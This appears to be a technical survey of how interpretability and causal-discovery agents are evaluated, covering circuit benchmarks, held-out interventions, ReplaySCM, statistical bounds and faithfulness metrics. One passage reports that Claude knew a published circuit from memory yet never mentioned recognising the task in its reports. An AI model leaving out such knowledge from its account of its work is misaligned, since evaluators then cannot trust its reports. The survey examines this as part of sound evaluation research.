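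Some disagreements may come from flaws in the reference. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a "previous token" head. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. The head's role is therefore narrower than its name suggests, although this does not refute the label, which came from a particular task.

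The box-tracking circuit gives stronger evidence because it was tested on its own task. The 40 heads in its largest group are supposed to fetch the correct object. Across 500 examples, only 12 attended most strongly to that object more than half the time, and one did so 2% of the time. The published list also places one head in three groups, which the matching score cannot represent properly because it allows only one role per component.

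An agent may also know the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-choosing circuit, it listed the heads and their roles from memory, without web access. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the experiments and mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it knew the answer. For the box-tracking task, Claude guessed a mechanism broadly similar to the published one without recalling the paper.

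To check whether the agent used its experiments at all, one test mixed scrambled values into the results. Accuracy dropped substantially once scrambled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Accuracy barely changed with less scrambling, and the agent may have filtered out the noise or relied on what it remembered.

### Swapping components with the same role

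Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The researchers swap the weights that determine where each head reads and, in a separate step, the weights that determine what it writes. They use the average change in the model's predictions as the distance between the two heads.

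A good grouping should have small distances within groups and large distances between them. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For five circuits, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published ones.

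The swap test can fail in the same way as single ablation. Suppose the two-copy system also contains a component E that always outputs 0 and nothing reads. After a swap, B outputs 0 and E copies A, but Y stays the same because C still carries the signal. The test would put B and E at distance zero, although B is a working copy and E does nothing. The test also scores only the grouping, so an agent could describe every group wrongly without losing points.

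### Taking the labels from the program

Compiled programs avoid both disputed and remembered labels. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark built from 84 InterpBench networks, which researchers had trained to follow known programs. For each of 163 components, Khan, Kohli and colleagues identified the program variable it carries, wrote a short description of its role and assigned one of five tags.

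| Tag | Type of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at one position | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a yes-or-no property of a token | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for instance as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Moves a value from one position to another | 11 |

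In the program that computes the fraction of x's, the MLP that detects x is an indicator and the head that averages its signal is an aggregator.

The agent received the circuit and five examples of the network's behaviour. It observed each component, proposed a role, and tested the proposal by intervening. It saw the five tags only at the end, so they could not shape its hypotheses. It also had to describe the whole task. Two language models marked the written answers, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower mark. On a sample, these marks agreed well with human raters' marks. The table gives the results for four models running the same agent.

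| Model | Correct tags | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Guessing that every MLP is a mapper and every attention head is an aggregator gets 104 of 163 right, or 64%, which makes the tag scores less impressive. Qwen3-Coder hardly improved on this, and its poor written descriptions suggest that it identified little of what the components do.

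The written descriptions are harder to guess, but the answer key may not match the trained network. In the fraction program, one agent correctly reported that a head computes the running fraction of x's, but added that it attends mainly to the x's. The judges gave the answer half marks because the head in the program attends equally to every token so far. They were right about the program, since on "x a c" equal attention to the signal 1, 0, 0 gives 1/3, while attention to the x alone would give 1. But the training method constrains only the head's output, so the trained head could produce it with a different attention pattern. An evaluator should check that pattern in the trained network before marking such a claim wrong.

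### A correct description without an experiment

Khan and colleagues also compared their agent with Claude Code, using the same language model on 31 of the tasks. Both agents described 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15. It observed the network without intervening in 12 others, and in the remaining 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has investigated the mechanism.

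Removing the testing stage from the researchers' own agent lowered tag accuracy modestly with Claude Sonnet (from 79% to 73%) and Gemini (from 76% to 69%), and raised it by one point with Qwen3-Coder. Human raters judged that GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed, so many of those tests produced no usable evidence. To reward experiments, a benchmark has to record which ones an agent ran and whether they could have refuted the agent's claim.

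They then tested the agent on ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. They determined the reference roles through their own interventions, and three people rated the agent's descriptions. Claude Sonnet got 8 right and 2 partly right, and GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the built networks, got 7 of the 10 wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's signal resembled the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on using scores from the built networks to choose a model.

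One head in that circuit had both kinds of role. It carries the third number to the end of the sum, but it matters only as a backup. Claude Sonnet first proposed that the head was a main carrier, then rejected that idea because ablating it alone did nothing. It next proposed that the head was a spare for two others. Ablating all three together reduced accuracy more than ablating only the other two, which confirmed the second proposal.

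## How are predictions about unseen interventions scored?

Claude Sonnet claimed that one head was a spare for two others. The claim predicted the result of an ablation, which the agent then ran. An evaluator can test a whole submitted mechanism the same way, using held-out interventions. The evaluator sets the same components to the same values in the real system and the submission, runs both on the same inputs, and compares the results.

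### Running the submission

In the rival account of the two-copy system, Y copies A, and B and C have no effect. This account matched every output when the system ran normally and under single ablations. Suppose the evaluator held out three more interventions. The table gives the true output first and the rival account's prediction second.

| Input (x1, x2) | B and C both set to 0 | B set to 1 | C set to 1 |
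|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Correct | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The rival gets 5 of 12 outputs right, and it gets no intervention completely right.

The score depends on what the evaluator counts. The evaluator could also compare the components that each intervention left alone, such as A and C when B is set to 1. The rival has the right formulas for these, so it gets 25 of 32 values right, or 78%. If an intervention counts as correct only when every value is right, the same predictions score 0 of 3.

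Errors can also spread, because when the evaluator runs a submission, each formula receives the values that the submission's earlier formulas produced. If a method mistakes A for "x1 OR x2" but gets everything else right, then on input (0,1) it is wrong about A, B, C and Y. To find the faulty formula, the evaluator can instead give each formula the recorded values of its direct causes, so that only the formula for A fails.

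### What is new about the test

A held-out intervention can differ in several ways from those a method has seen, each of which tests something different. The table shows how five of these apply to the rival account.

| What is new | Example | What it tests | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | B set to 0 on (1,1), after the other three inputs | Whether known effects extend to new inputs | 1 of 1 |
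| Target | C set to 0, after A and B | Whether the graph gives the right effect for an untouched component | 4 of 4 |
| Forced value | B set to 1, after B set to 0 | Whether the formulas hold outside the values already tried | 1 of 4 |
| Combination | B and C set to 0 together, after each alone | Whether the account captures interactions | 3 of 4 |
| Wiring | C reads x1 instead of A | Whether each component's function holds in a new arrangement | 3 of 4 |

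In the last row, C now equals x1, so the true output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. The rival still predicts that Y follows A, so it is wrong on (1,0). Rewiring is a demanding test because the submission has to describe each component separately from the circuit around it. The results are also harder to interpret in a trained network. B and C accept any binary value, but an attention head that receives signals from an unfamiliar source may behave in ways that no account of its normal role would predict.

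Predicting outcomes for new inputs is a weak test of whether an agent has recovered the causal mechanism. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated laboratory where a hidden SCM determines a crystal's properties, including its resonance frequency. An agent studied earlier measurements, could intervene on one crystal, and had to predict the frequency of a second crystal that followed the same SCM. On systems of six variables, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort predicted the exact frequency 92% of the time from observations alone, but the F1 of its causal graph was only 0.471. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% while its F1 rose to 0.80.

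The design helps explain this gap. The agent could see all the second crystal's other properties, so it needed only the formula for frequency, even if it was wrong about how those other properties affect one another. A held-out intervention on one of those properties would have required the agent to know more of the graph, provided that it had to predict the consequences without seeing the other properties first.

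CausaLab also illustrates why the evaluator has to specify the kind of intervention. In its linear systems, setting a property X to v replaces only the constant in its formula:

X = v + Σ wₚ·p,

where the sum runs over X's direct causes p, each with a weight wₚ. The causes still affect X. If the evaluator ran a correct submission with X fixed at v, its predictions would usually be wrong.

### ReplaySCM

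The fullest test of this kind is ReplaySCM, which Batzoglou released in May 2026. A program generates a hidden causal model with six to ten binary variables and shuffles their names. Three of the variables are roots, the system's inputs, and formulas built from "not", "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "if and only if" determine the rest.

In ReplaySCM, a contestant receives 8 to 11 training tables, most with 10 to 12 rows. Each table records every variable under one intervention, or under none. An intervention can force several variables at once, either to fixed values or to values that change from row to row. The contestant submits a formula for each variable that isn't a root. The evaluator runs the formulas on the training tables and on eight more tables whose interventions were kept out of the training set. The interventions only force values, so ReplaySCM does not test rewiring.

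A table counts as correct only if every value the formulas had to compute is right. If a submission had an independent 95% chance of getting each of 12 rows right, it would get the whole table right only 54% of the time. To pass a problem, a submission must reproduce all the training tables and all eight held-out ones.

Easy problems would make the benchmark meaningless, so the generator looks for short, wrong formulas that happen to fit the training data. It then adds interventions that show these formulas are wrong, and accepts a problem only after eliminating 75% to 95% of them, depending on the problem type.

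The table shows results on 250 problems in which contestants were given the roots but not the order of the other variables. The last two rows show results for conventional programs. One uses structure-learning software to propose each variable's causes and then fits formulas to them, and the other searches for formulas directly.

| System | Fits all training data | Passes every held-out test | Parent F1 | All parents right |
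|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 29.2% | 0.891 | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 16.4% | 0.844 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 12.0% | 0.805 | 15.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.8% | 10.4% | 0.774 | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.6% | 9.6% | 0.740 | 8.6% |
| Structure learning | 99.6% | 62.0% | – | – |
| Formula search | 90.0% | 53.6% | – | – |

GPT-5.4's graphs score well on individual arrows, with an F1 of 0.891, but it found all the parents of every variable in only 28% of problems because small errors accumulate across variables. It identified all the parents of a given variable 74% of the time, and a problem has three to seven variables that need formulas. With five such variables and independent errors, the chance of getting all of them right would be 0.742⁵, or 22%.

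The structure-learning program fitted the training data in 249 of 250 problems but passed every held-out test in only 155 (62%). It failed mostly because more than one model fitted the training data and it often chose the wrong one, not because it searched poorly. A fair comparison score for the language models is therefore closer to 62% than to 100%. Passing every held-out test also does not guarantee that the model is right, since only 48 of GPT-5.4's 73 passes matched the true formulas throughout.

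The language models more often failed at the earlier step of fitting the data they had. They were probably held back by having to answer without tools or feedback, which meant they could not run their formulas and correct them. Yang and colleagues found that failed agents often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted their own data, and that one explicit checking step raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. An agent that could write code might also run one of the conventional programs. ReplaySCM's published scores therefore measure what these models could infer unaided, and are weak evidence of what they could achieve as agents.

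Batzoglou logged the models' answers between February and April 2026. Newer models seem to have no published scores, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### Hiding more of the structure

To find out which information matters, Batzoglou presented 100 of the causal models in four ways. Contestants received the full order of the variables, only coarse blocks of that order, only the list of roots, or none of these. The table gives the share of held-out tables that each contestant reproduced exactly.

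| Model | Full order | Blocks | Roots only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.8% | 77.4% | 72.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 67.1% | 48.9% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% | 11.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 53.9% | 45.5% | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.9% | 41.0% | 32.1% | 8.1% |

Batzoglou concludes that hiding the order and hiding the roots cause the largest losses. Hiding the order clearly lowered most models' scores, but GPT-5.4's fell by only 2.5 points. Hiding the roots sharply lowered every model's score. GPT-5.4 identified the three roots in 24% of problems, while the structure-learning program identified them in 79% and still reproduced 87% of the held-out tables.

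Scoring is also less reliable when the contestant chooses the roots. The evaluator copies the values of declared roots from the data and checks only the remaining variables, so a method could avoid a difficult variable by declaring it a root. Batzoglou reports the accuracy of the root set separately because a wrong root set can still fit the data.

Another task supplies a causal model that fits the training data and asks for a different model that also fits. The contestant must then give an intervention on one variable and a case in which the two models make different predictions under that intervention. For the two-copy system, a valid answer would be the rival account, the intervention "set B to 1", and the input (0,0).

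The language models did much better at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of the problems with a hidden order, but found a fitting model for only 11% of the matching problems when it started from the data. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 84% and 62%. Most successful answers changed only a small part of the supplied model. These results show that a language model can edit a mechanism and design a test for the edit, which is useful for checking an explanation but much easier than finding one.

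### Adding counterexamples

If several models fit the training data, a low score may reflect missing evidence more than poor reasoning. Batzoglou therefore added data to the same 100 problems in two stages, without changing the held-out tests. The first stage added three or four tables to each problem, chosen to cover more combinations of values among the variables that precede each formula in the order of computation. The second stage covered all the combinations that the program checked for. It then went through every wrong model that the language models or conventional programs had found and, if that model still fitted the data, added an intervention that ruled it out.

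Before these additions, at least one system had found a wrong model that fitted the training data in 72% of the problems with a hidden order. The first stage reduced this to 34% and the second to zero. The searches were limited, so this does not prove that only one model fits the training data in each problem.

With the extra data, GPT-5.4 fitted the training data less often, but a fit became a much more reliable sign that it would pass the held-out tests. On the original problems, it fitted the training data in 62 cases and passed every held-out test in 31 of them. After both stages, it fitted the data in 43 of 99 cases and passed every held-out test in all 43. The additional tables made it harder to find a model that fitted, perhaps partly because they made the prompts longer. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15 passes to 30 in the same comparison.

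The result supports adding targeted interventions to the training data. However, the second stage was designed to eliminate wrong answers that the same systems had given, which partly guarantees the result. A new kind of method could still find a wrong model that fits the data.

### What a score must beat

The conventional programs in ReplaySCM indicate how well a method could do. An evaluator also needs baselines that indicate how well a contestant could do without understanding the mechanism:

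- **No effect.** Predict that the output stays as it was without the intervention.
- **Sum of single effects.** For an intervention on B and C, start from the normal output and add the change caused by each one alone.
- **Nearest seen intervention.** Repeat the result of the seen intervention that has the most targets and values in common with the new one.

The rival account gets 5 of 12 outputs right on the three held-out interventions. The no-effect baseline also gets 5, because the rival treats B and C as irrelevant and so makes the same predictions. Adding single effects also predicts no change when both copies are set to 0, since neither has an effect alone. This method has no measurement for setting B or C to 1, so it assumes no effect there too. If the evaluator judges nearness by shared target, the nearest seen intervention to "B set to 1" is "B set to 0", and repeating its result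 also gives 5 of 12. The rival account therefore scores no better than these baselines on this test.

Always answering 1 does better than all of them. It gets 8 of 12 outputs right and two of the three interventions completely right, because those two force Y to 1. An evaluator should therefore also check constant answers and, where possible, balance the outcomes. ReplaySCM's rule that a submission must first fit the training data would exclude the one that always answers 1.

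A simple way to include a baseline is to report

skill = 1 − (error of the submission) / (error of the baseline).

Skill is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as the baseline, and negative for less accurate ones. With the sum of single effects as the baseline, Tomaszewski's program had a skill of −5.9 on all held-out pairs of ablations but 0.48 on the planted interacting pairs. A single average would have hidden that difference, as would a learning curve that tracks error as the number of permitted experiments grows.

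Another possible baseline is a language model that forecasts each outcome from the earlier experiments without writing down a mechanism. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that its explicit models predicted better than such forecasters. However, the explicit models also used numerical fitting and simulation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a mechanism.

### How many tests are enough

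A score on a sample of interventions is only an estimate of the score on all the interventions that the evaluator could have drawn. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator draws n tests independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average is within

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true mean. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.05, so

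n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8,

and the evaluator needs 738 tests. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

The tests must be independent. Ten interventions, each run on 74 inputs, give 740 outputs but only ten draws from the population of interventions. An intervention that exposes a mistake about B may expose it on most of the inputs. For example, the rival account's three errors under "B set to 1" all have the same cause.

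The eight held-out tables in a ReplaySCM problem are too few to estimate a single submission's failure rate precisely. If they were random draws, a submission that failed on 31% of all possible interventions would have about a 5% chance of passing all eight. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 passes in a row. ReplaySCM gives a more precise estimate of a method's average over many problems. With 250 problems, Hoeffding's margin is 8.6 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.4's 29% and the structure-learning program's 62% is far too large to be sampling error.

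For a small system, sampling is unnecessary. An evaluator can run all 104 cases of the two-copy system.

### Choosing tests while the results come in

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance. Researchers often check results as they arrive, stop when the score looks good, or look for more failures after finding one. Any of these can make the bound's margin of error wrong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides margins that remain valid in these cases.

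To allow for repeated checking, Asiaee divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The share for the check after n tests is

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

and these shares add up to δ. The evaluator puts δₙ in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula and can then stop at any time. The price is high. After 738 tests the margin is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,200 tests.

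A second construction reduces the cost by taking account of how much the scores vary. Imagine a gambler who thinks that the true mean is not m. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each test, so that after n tests the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where Yₜ is the score on test t and λₜ is a bet chosen before seeing it. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore rule out any m for which it does. When nearly every test gives the same score, the capital grows quickly for wrong values of m, and a short run of tests is enough.

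Asiaee tried both constructions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations under test were smaller versions of the network that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the values of some kept units, in both the original and the smaller network, with values from another image, then checked whether the two networks named the same digit. For one smaller network, which agreed with the original on 99% of tests, the Hoeffding version needed 1,141 tests to establish agreement of at least 90%, while the betting version needed 64.

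If an evaluator chooses tests that a submission is likely to fail, the average score will be too low. Suppose a population contains ten equally likely interventions and a submission fails on one, so its true failure rate is 10%. If the evaluator uses half the tests on that known failure and draws the other half at random from the population, the submission will fail 55% of the tests on average.

Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result. If Π(I) is the probability of intervention I in the stated population and q(I) is its probability under the evaluator's method of choosing, the weight is

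w = Π(I) / q(I).

In the example, the failing intervention has a weight of 0.10/0.55, or 0.18, and 55% × 0.18 recovers the true rate of 10%. Some tests must always come from the original population. If a share α comes from the search for failures, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps a single result from dominating the average. The evaluator must also decide how to choose each test before seeing its score.

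The correction makes adaptive testing valid, but Asiaee's experiments don't show that adaptive testing needs fewer tests than random sampling. A sampler that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 tests to show that agreement was below 70%, while random sampling took 88. The adaptive sampler took 3,800 tests to show that agreement was at least 90%, while random sampling took 1,217. There were only five runs of each, and failures were so common in the first task that random sampling found them easily. Searching for failures could still help when they are rare, which is when an evaluator would most want to do it.

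When a benchmark compares many submissions, the evaluator also has to allow for the chance that the best one was lucky. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of submissions. With 20 submissions, a margin of 0.05 that holds for all of them at once requires 1,337 tests instead of 738. To compare two submissions, the evaluator should give both the same tests, because the difference between their scores usually varies less than either score.

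### Which interventions the score is about

A narrow margin applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew the tests, and Asiaee calls for evaluators to state that population. In the digit network example, the smaller network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is the network's real score, because each measures agreement on a different population of tests.

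The rival account gives the same lesson without any sampling error. The table scores it on every intervention in four populations.

| Population | Outputs right | Interventions completely right |
|---|---|---|
| Any of A, B and C set to 0, alone or together | 27 of 28 (96%) | 6 of 7 |
| One of A, B and C set to 0 or 1 | 18 of 24 (75%) | 4 of 6 |
| All interventions on A, B and C | 64 of 104 (62%) | 14 of 26 |
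| The three held-out interventions | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0 of 3 |

An evaluator who used only ablations could report a score of 96% for an account that is wrong about two of the system's three internal components. The 42% score is no more representative, because the three held-out interventions were chosen to reveal the rival account's errors.

Accurate prediction across a broad population of interventions is better evidence of a correct mechanism. *Model Discovery Agent* cites a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that connects reliable prediction over a rich class of interventions with having a causal model, but cautions that its finite set of held-out tests does not establish that the causal model is correct. Asiaee likewise distinguishes an estimate's accuracy from whether the explanation captures the causal structure.

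Benchmark designers should therefore fix the population, and the weight of each kind of intervention, before they see any submissions. They should also report results for new values, new combinations and rewiring separately, because a method can do well on one and fail on another. The worst result is worth reporting next to the average because the weights don't affect it. For example, the rival account gets all four predictions wrong when A is set to 0 and B to 1, and the worst result will show this if the test includes that intervention.

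## Can the wrong circuit get the better faithfulness score?

An evaluator can run a submission that contains formulas, but most automatic discovery methods return only a list of components and connections. Evaluators therefore usually judge these results by their faithfulness. Researchers also use faithfulness to search for circuits and to choose which one to present as the explanation.

### Computing the score

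The evaluator runs the network on a prompt, replaces the signal on every connection outside the circuit, and compares the output with the intact network's. When the task is to choose between "Mary" and "John", researchers often compare margins. The margin is the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one:

margin recovered = (margin with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (margin of the intact network) × 100%.

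If the circuit's margin is 3 and the intact network's is 4, the circuit recovers 75% of the margin. This percentage can exceed 100%, and it is negative if the circuit scores the wrong name higher than the right one.

Another measure compares probabilities. If p is the intact network's probability for each answer and q is the circuit's, then

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q).

This is 0 when the probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge, so a more faithful circuit has a lower average KL.

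The components inside the circuit keep computing during this run, but some of their inputs come from the replacements. Suppose a system computes A = x1 AND x2 and has a component K that always outputs 1, and Y is 1 when A and K are equal. Since K is always 1, Y always equals A. The table compares two one-component circuits by the share of inputs on which Y is still correct.

| Circuit | Other component set to 0 | Other component's value taken from a random input |
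|---|---|---|
| A only | 0% | 100% |
| K only | 75% | 62.5% on average |

A carries all the information about the input, and the circuit with only A scores perfectly when K's value comes from another input. Setting K to 0, a value it never normally takes, makes Y the opposite of A, so the same circuit is wrong on every input. With A set to 0 instead, the circuit with only K outputs 0 on every input and gets the better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change in the components' inputs context distortion.

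### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers already knew that faithfulness depends on how they ablate. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, a 2024 paper by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, rescored the published name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the margin. When Miller and his co-authors ablated connections instead of whole components, and only at the text positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and using replacement values averaged over more prompts raised it.

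The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the intact margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the intact average gives 85%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. On a few real prompts, the name-choosing circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the intact margin, large errors that its good average did not reflect.

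The ground-truth circuit can also depend on the ablation. In the compiled Tracr network that computes the fraction of x's, an attention head needs each token's position and reads it directly from the input. The positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing that signal with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zero removes the position information.

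In an earlier comparison of three discovery methods, the reference circuit, which was treated as the true one, included this connection, although the methods searched using values from other prompts. None of them fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit that matched the search and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

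### Ranking circuits of the same size

If changing the ablation raised or lowered every score together, an evaluator could still use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested whether the ranking of circuits is reliable. They used published circuits for four language-model tasks (choosing a name, completing a year with a later one, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym) and the planted circuits of ten InterpBench networks.

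They then made candidates by replacing components in each reference circuit with the same number from outside it. They replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit, typically making 30 random versions at each level. Every candidate for a task had the same size, so a circuit could not score higher by keeping more of the network.

Geng and colleagues gave each candidate two scores. Faithfulness came from the average KL on 100 validation prompts. Answer agreement was the share of 100 unseen prompts on which the candidate gave the same answer as the intact network, even if that answer was wrong. (For the year task, any later year counted.) When measuring answer agreement, they always replaced the outside signals with values from other prompts. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the lower answer agreement.

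The table gives the percentage of candidate pairs that faithfulness misranked, depending on what replaced the outside signals.

| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Completing a year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Ten InterpBench networks | 0.7 to 16.3 | 1.1 to 21.6 | 8.4 to 70.2 |

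With zeros as the replacement values, the faithfulness score ranked the better circuit higher less often than chance on the year task. When the ranking was wrong, the circuit that scored higher had answer agreement 25.5 points lower on average than the other circuit. On the name task, averages caused more errors than zeros.

The most serious failure occurred in an InterpBench network with a planted circuit. Under zero ablation, all 30 circuits with 75% of their connections replaced got better faithfulness scores than the planted circuit, although they reproduced only 11% of the network's answers on average. InterpBench's training method may be partly responsible, since it lets components outside the planted circuit supply constants that later layers need, as K does in the small example.

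Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and cut every circuit they found to the size of the reference circuit. They compared pairs of circuits from the same method, again using values from other prompts. On the four language-model tasks, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 13.2% of pairs from subnetwork probing, 15.9% from edge attribution patching, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from edge attribution patching with averaged gradients. On InterpBench, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. Measuring faithfulness by margins or differences in probability gave similar results on the language-model tasks.

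Most of these mistakes led to small losses. The median loss on the language-model tasks was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers in 300, and only 36 of 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. A different sample of prompts could reverse many of these small differences, so the rates of 13% to 24% mostly describe choices between nearly equal circuits. Large losses were more common with zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points.

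### Is answer agreement the right standard?

Answer agreement also comes from an ablation test that replaces every signal outside the circuit, so context distortion can affect it too. When faithfulness also uses values from other prompts, both scores depend on the same kind of replacement. They can still disagree because they use different prompts and measure different things.

For example, suppose the intact network gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 40%. One circuit gives "Mary" 49%, and another gives it 95%. Their KL divergences from the network are 0.02 and 0.56, so the first circuit gets the better faithfulness score, although its top answer is "John". The second scores better on answer agreement because its top answer matches the network's. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking, but it isn't obvious which circuit reproduces the network better.

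Their defence is that a recovered mechanism should at least reproduce the network's behaviour on unseen prompts. The planted InterpBench circuits match it on 97% to 100% of answers, and the published name-choosing circuit on 99%. Agreement also generally falls as the edits replace more of a reference circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the outputs without being the actual mechanism, so their results are only about behaviour.

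This defence supports using answer agreement to detect badly damaged circuits, but it gives less reason to think that the measure can identify the true one. In nine of the ten InterpBench networks, circuits found by edge attribution patching with averaged gradients had higher average agreement than the planted circuit, and in the tenth both scored 100%. In another case, candidates with 75% of their connections replaced still matched the network on 90% of answers. Among the published circuits for the other language-model tasks, the acronym circuit agrees with the model on 88% of answers but the documentation circuit agrees on only 34%, so the better of two documentation circuits may still disagree with the model on most prompts.

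The InterpBench reference circuits are also much larger than the planted graphs. To make each circuit behave as it did in the original benchmark, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each planted component. In one network, this increased the number of connections from 30 to 587. Some of the added connections may do nothing, in which case swapping them would not damage the mechanism.

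InterpBench would allow a more direct test. An evaluator could rank the candidates by how much of the planted graph they contain, then count how often faithfulness scores reverse that order. The existing results are strong evidence that zero ablation can reject a good circuit, but the smaller disagreements are weak evidence about which circuit is closer to the true graph.

### Putting signals back

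To test whether context distortion caused the errors, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery methods' outputs. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in answer agreement, and the faithfulness score ranked them wrongly on both the validation prompts and the unseen ones. They saved the intact network's signals for each prompt and used some of them in place of the replacements, without changing either circuit.

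They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and tried up to 50 random sets of groups for each pair. A set counted as a repair only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the signals into a single component.

A repair can succeed for more than one reason. In the small example, restoring K to 1 fixes the circuit that keeps A because it returns a constant the circuit needs. Restoring A would also fix the circuit that keeps only K, but only because A supplies the answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can supply information the circuit would not compute itself.

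They also did not compare their repairs with a matched random control. With 50 attempts per pair, the same search might turn many correct rankings into wrong ones, and running it on 100 correctly ranked pairs would measure how often. The 96 repairs show that these rankings depend on the surrounding signals, but without that comparison they are weaker evidence that restoring normal signals makes rankings more accurate in general.

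### Patches that open an unused pathway

Ablation can remove a signal that a good circuit needs, which makes the circuit look bad. Patching can make an irrelevant component look important by creating a signal that the network doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens when researchers patch a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) instead of a whole component.

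Their smallest example has an input x and three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3,

so y equals x, and h3 carries it. Changing h1 has no effect. Changing h2 would have an effect, but h2 is always 0.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5, along the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The experimenter would expect this output from replacing the stored input, but h3 still holds 1. The patch switched on h2 because the two runs differ in h1, a difference that normally affects nothing.

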